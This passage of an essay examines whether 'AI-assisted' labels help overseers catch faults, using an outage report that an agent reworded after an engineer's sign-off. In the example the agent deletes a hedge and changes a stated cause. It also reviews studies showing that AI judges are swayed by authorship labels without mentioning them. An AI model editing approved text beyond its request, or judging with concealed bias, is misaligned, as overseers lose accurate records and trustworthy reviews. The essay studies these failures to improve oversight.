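| Human-translated news | 0.20 (4 students) | 0.04 (4 students) |
| Machine-translated literature | 0.29 (2 students) | 0.30 (6 students) |
| Human-translated literature | 0.01 (8 students) | – |

Students did better on news, which resembles an outage report more than literature does, when they believed they were correcting a person's work. Supporters of AI labels would hope for the opposite. But the figure for machine-translated news depends on one student. The beliefs also weren't assigned at random, so weak translators may simply be worse at guessing whether a person or a machine produced the text.

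Li and Daems also describe a more informative experiment from 2020, in which Daems and Macken deceived professional translators about whether a person or a machine had translated a text. The translators changed and improved machine translations most when they thought a person had written them, and they improved human translations more when they thought a machine had produced them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI label simply makes people more careful. Professionals may follow different routines for each kind of text, such as making only the necessary corrections to machine output, and when the label is false, they may look for faults they would usually ignore.

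Reviewers' beliefs about earlier checks may also matter. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* reports that reviewers didn't make significantly more changes to raw machine translations than to translations that a human editor had already corrected. The researcher Aleš Tamchyna suspected the reviewers expected the text to be correct already. An overseer who received version 3 with the engineer's name on it could easily make the same assumption.

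### AI reviewers

The utility could also have a second AI system check the first agent's work. That wouldn't count as human review under the EU's guidelines, but it could catch some errors before a person read the report. AI reviewers respond to labels too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers asked AI models to choose the better of two texts, one labeled as human-written and the other as AI-written, and swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when it was labeled as human-written and 62% when it was labeled as AI-written. For factual answers, the figures were 45% and 41%. An outage report is closer to a factual answer than to a story, so the label might have little effect on an AI reviewer's judgment.

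*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that human readers and AI models both favoured writing with a human label, though by different amounts. The bias remained when the other label described the author as "an award-winning AI". Adding an AI reviewer therefore won't necessarily correct a human reviewer's bias.

AI reviewers' explanations may not reveal this influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred texts with a human label to those with an AI label, and both to texts of unknown origin. They almost never mentioned the label when explaining their choices. Someone reading an AI reviewer's explanation for approving the outage report would probably not learn whether a label had influenced the decision.

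A label that names a particular model can bias the review when the reviewer is also a model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that AI reviewers scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the label credited them than when it credited another model. If the utility used one model both to edit and to check the report, it might do better to hide the model's name from the reviewer.

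GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, but more recent results don't suggest that the problem has gone away. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026), the effect of a label depended on both the model and the document. Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher when the label credited a rival model, while Gemini scored another text 0.28 points lower. The utility therefore couldn't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points to every labelled report.

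These experiments measured scores and preferences, so they don't show whether a label helps an AI reviewer find faults. Instructions can help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models manuscripts that contained errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. Stronger models would presumably find more, but an instruction to compare the stated cause with the inspection records is still likely to be more useful than a note that AI wrote the text.

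### What a missing label implies

Once an organisation labels some of its work, people may draw conclusions from a missing label. Pennycook and colleagues found that people trusted unlabelled news more when other items carried a misinformation warning, because they assumed the unlabelled items had passed a check. They named this the implied truth effect.

AI labels seem to have a similar effect. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. People used labels about an image's origin to judge whether the claim was true. When the AI images were labelled, people were less likely to believe false claims with those images, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images.

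Explaining the policy may not prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research, the implied truth effect persisted even after participants had learned how the labelling worked. In the paper's own experiment, 30 people looked at photographs and AI-generated pictures of faces, some of which had a label. The labels changed how people distributed their attention, leading to more but shorter fixations, but did not increase total viewing time.

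This possibility also complicates the Chalmers result. The researchers told participants that their imaginary employer required labels on all AI-generated code, so any unlabelled passage appeared to be human work. Participants may have spent more time than usual on labelled passages, less than usual on unlabelled ones, or both. Finding out which would require a third group to review the same code for an imaginary employer with no labelling policy.

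A missing label is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because labelling systems miss a lot of AI content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of four social media platforms by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 61% of uploads with standard signals of AI origin received a label. The utility could label its own reports more reliably, since it has every version.

Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content as well as AI content. Labels showing each report's approval status would be more useful to an overseer. They could read "unchanged since sign-off", "changed by an agent after sign-off" and "history unknown". An overseer would then not have to guess whether a report had no label because it was safe or because the labelling system had missed it. Software could assign the first label by comparing the file with the approved version, without inferring who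 wrote what.

### How much a label can tell an overseer

Even an accurate label helps an overseer find faults only if labelled work is faulty more often than other work. In an example with invented figures, the utility produces 1,000 documents in a year, and 98 contain a serious fault. Without labels, the overseer expects 9.8% of documents to be faulty. The utility would label 900 documents under a broad rule that covers any use of AI, but only 100 under a narrow rule that covers documents an agent changed after sign-off.

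| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled documents | 900 | 100 |
| Faulty among the labelled | 90 (10%) | 25 (25%) |
| Unlabelled documents | 100 | 900 |
| Faulty among the unlabelled | 8 (8%) | 73 (8.1%) |

The broad label raises the expected fault rate from 9.8% to only 10%, while the narrow one raises it to 25%. The same comparison can be made with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

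odds of a fault, given the label = odds of a fault × P(label | faulty) / P(label | sound)

The last fraction compares how often the label appears on faulty documents and on sound ones. Under the broad rule, 91.8% of faulty documents and 89.8% of sound ones have the label, for a ratio of 1.02. A ratio of 1 would mean that the label didn't help find faults. Under the narrow rule, the shares are 25.5% and 8.3%, and the ratio is about 3.1.

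Suppose the overseer has time to check 100 documents thoroughly and catches 80% of the faults in them. Checking 100 of the 900 documents with the broad label would catch 8 faulty ones on average, hardly more than checking 100 documents at random. Checking the 100 with the narrow label would catch 20.

The broad label could also add a lot of review time. If each review takes ten minutes and a label adds a third to that, as it did to the time spent on the six-line passage at Chalmers, the broad rule would add 50 hours a year at the utility and the narrow rule less than six. Overseers also could not easily learn from experience that the broad label was worth the extra time, since 50 labelled documents would contain about five faulty ones and 50 unlabelled documents about four.

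The broad label can still be useful for other purposes. A resident who objects to AI on principle, or a researcher who wants to know how common AI use is, would learn more from it than from the narrow label.

### When a narrow label fails

The narrow label depends on the assumption that changes after sign-off are riskier than other changes. This is plausible, because no person has checked them, but the true rate might be 12% rather than 25%. An organisation could test this by having someone check a random sample of labelled and unlabelled documents each year. If the rates were similar, it should label another feature, such as a changed number or cause.

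Labelling errors would also weaken it. Suppose the software labels only 60 of the 100 documents that an agent changed after sign-off, and wrongly labels 45 of the other 900. About 19 of the 105 labelled documents would then be faulty, or 18% instead of 25%. Employees could also weaken it deliberately. Someone who knew that the label led to an extra check could remove the label by approving version 3 without reading it.

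The more serious danger is that overseers will neglect unlabelled documents, because 73 of the 98 faulty documents are unlabelled. Suppose overseers catch half of the 98, or 49, when there are no labels. With the narrow label, they catch 20 of the 25 faulty documents that are labelled, so they need to catch at least 29 of the other 73 to do as well as before. If the missing label reassured them enough to lower their success rate on unlabelled work from 50% to below 40%, the utility would publish more faulty documents than it did without labels. It should therefore keep checking a random share of unlabelled documents and measuring how many faults its overseers miss.

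### A label or a view of the changes

Suppose the utility appoints an overseer for version 3 of the outage report. If the label is just "AI-assisted", the overseer knows only that AI took part at some point. The report takes about four minutes to read. Even a very attentive overseer would miss the deletion unless they remembered version 2 or checked the inspection records.

The label "changed by an agent after sign-off" is better because it shows the overseer that the engineer's approval doesn't cover this text. It would also correct the assumption that someone has already checked everything. But it still doesn't indicate what to look for.

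A view of the changes solves that problem but takes more time. At three seconds each, checking 400 rewordings and one deleted "probably" would take 20 minutes. If software listed the riskiest changes first, the overseer could find and restore the "probably" within a minute. But the ranking would have to be reliable, because an overseer who trusted it might ignore everything further down. *QE4PE* (2025), a study that highlighted likely errors for 42 professional translators, notes that researchers had often measured how accurate such highlights are but had seldom studied how they affect what editors do.

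The view should also include the instruction to the agent. In the Chalmers experiment, 14 participants used the prompt in the label. Seven of them, at least some of the time, treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. One questioned whether the author had intended a result that didn't match the prompt. An overseer who saw the request "improve readability" beside an edit that changed a cause would have good reason to ask the same question.

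The engineer's name and rank are better left out until the overseer has finished reviewing. Microsoft's engineers rated identical code more highly when a senior colleague had supposedly written it, and the overseer of version 3 might likewise defer to an engineer who never saw the text. AI reviewers may have the same weakness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines biases including authority bias, in which a comment implying an expert author leads an AI reviewer to judge code more favourably.

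There is little direct evidence that showing reviewers the changes helps, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) leaves open which records improve the review of AI-written pull requests, and lists histories of the work, test logs and stated reasons as candidates. Researchers could use the outage report to test this. They could give one group of engineers version 3 with a bare label, another group the same text with the narrow label, and a third the list of changes, then count how many in each group restored "probably". If a fifth of the first group and three fifths of the third restored it, about 25 engineers per group would normally be enough to detect the difference. The researchers should also plant an error in a passage the agent hadn't touched since sign-off, to find out whether the list made people neglect the rest of the report.
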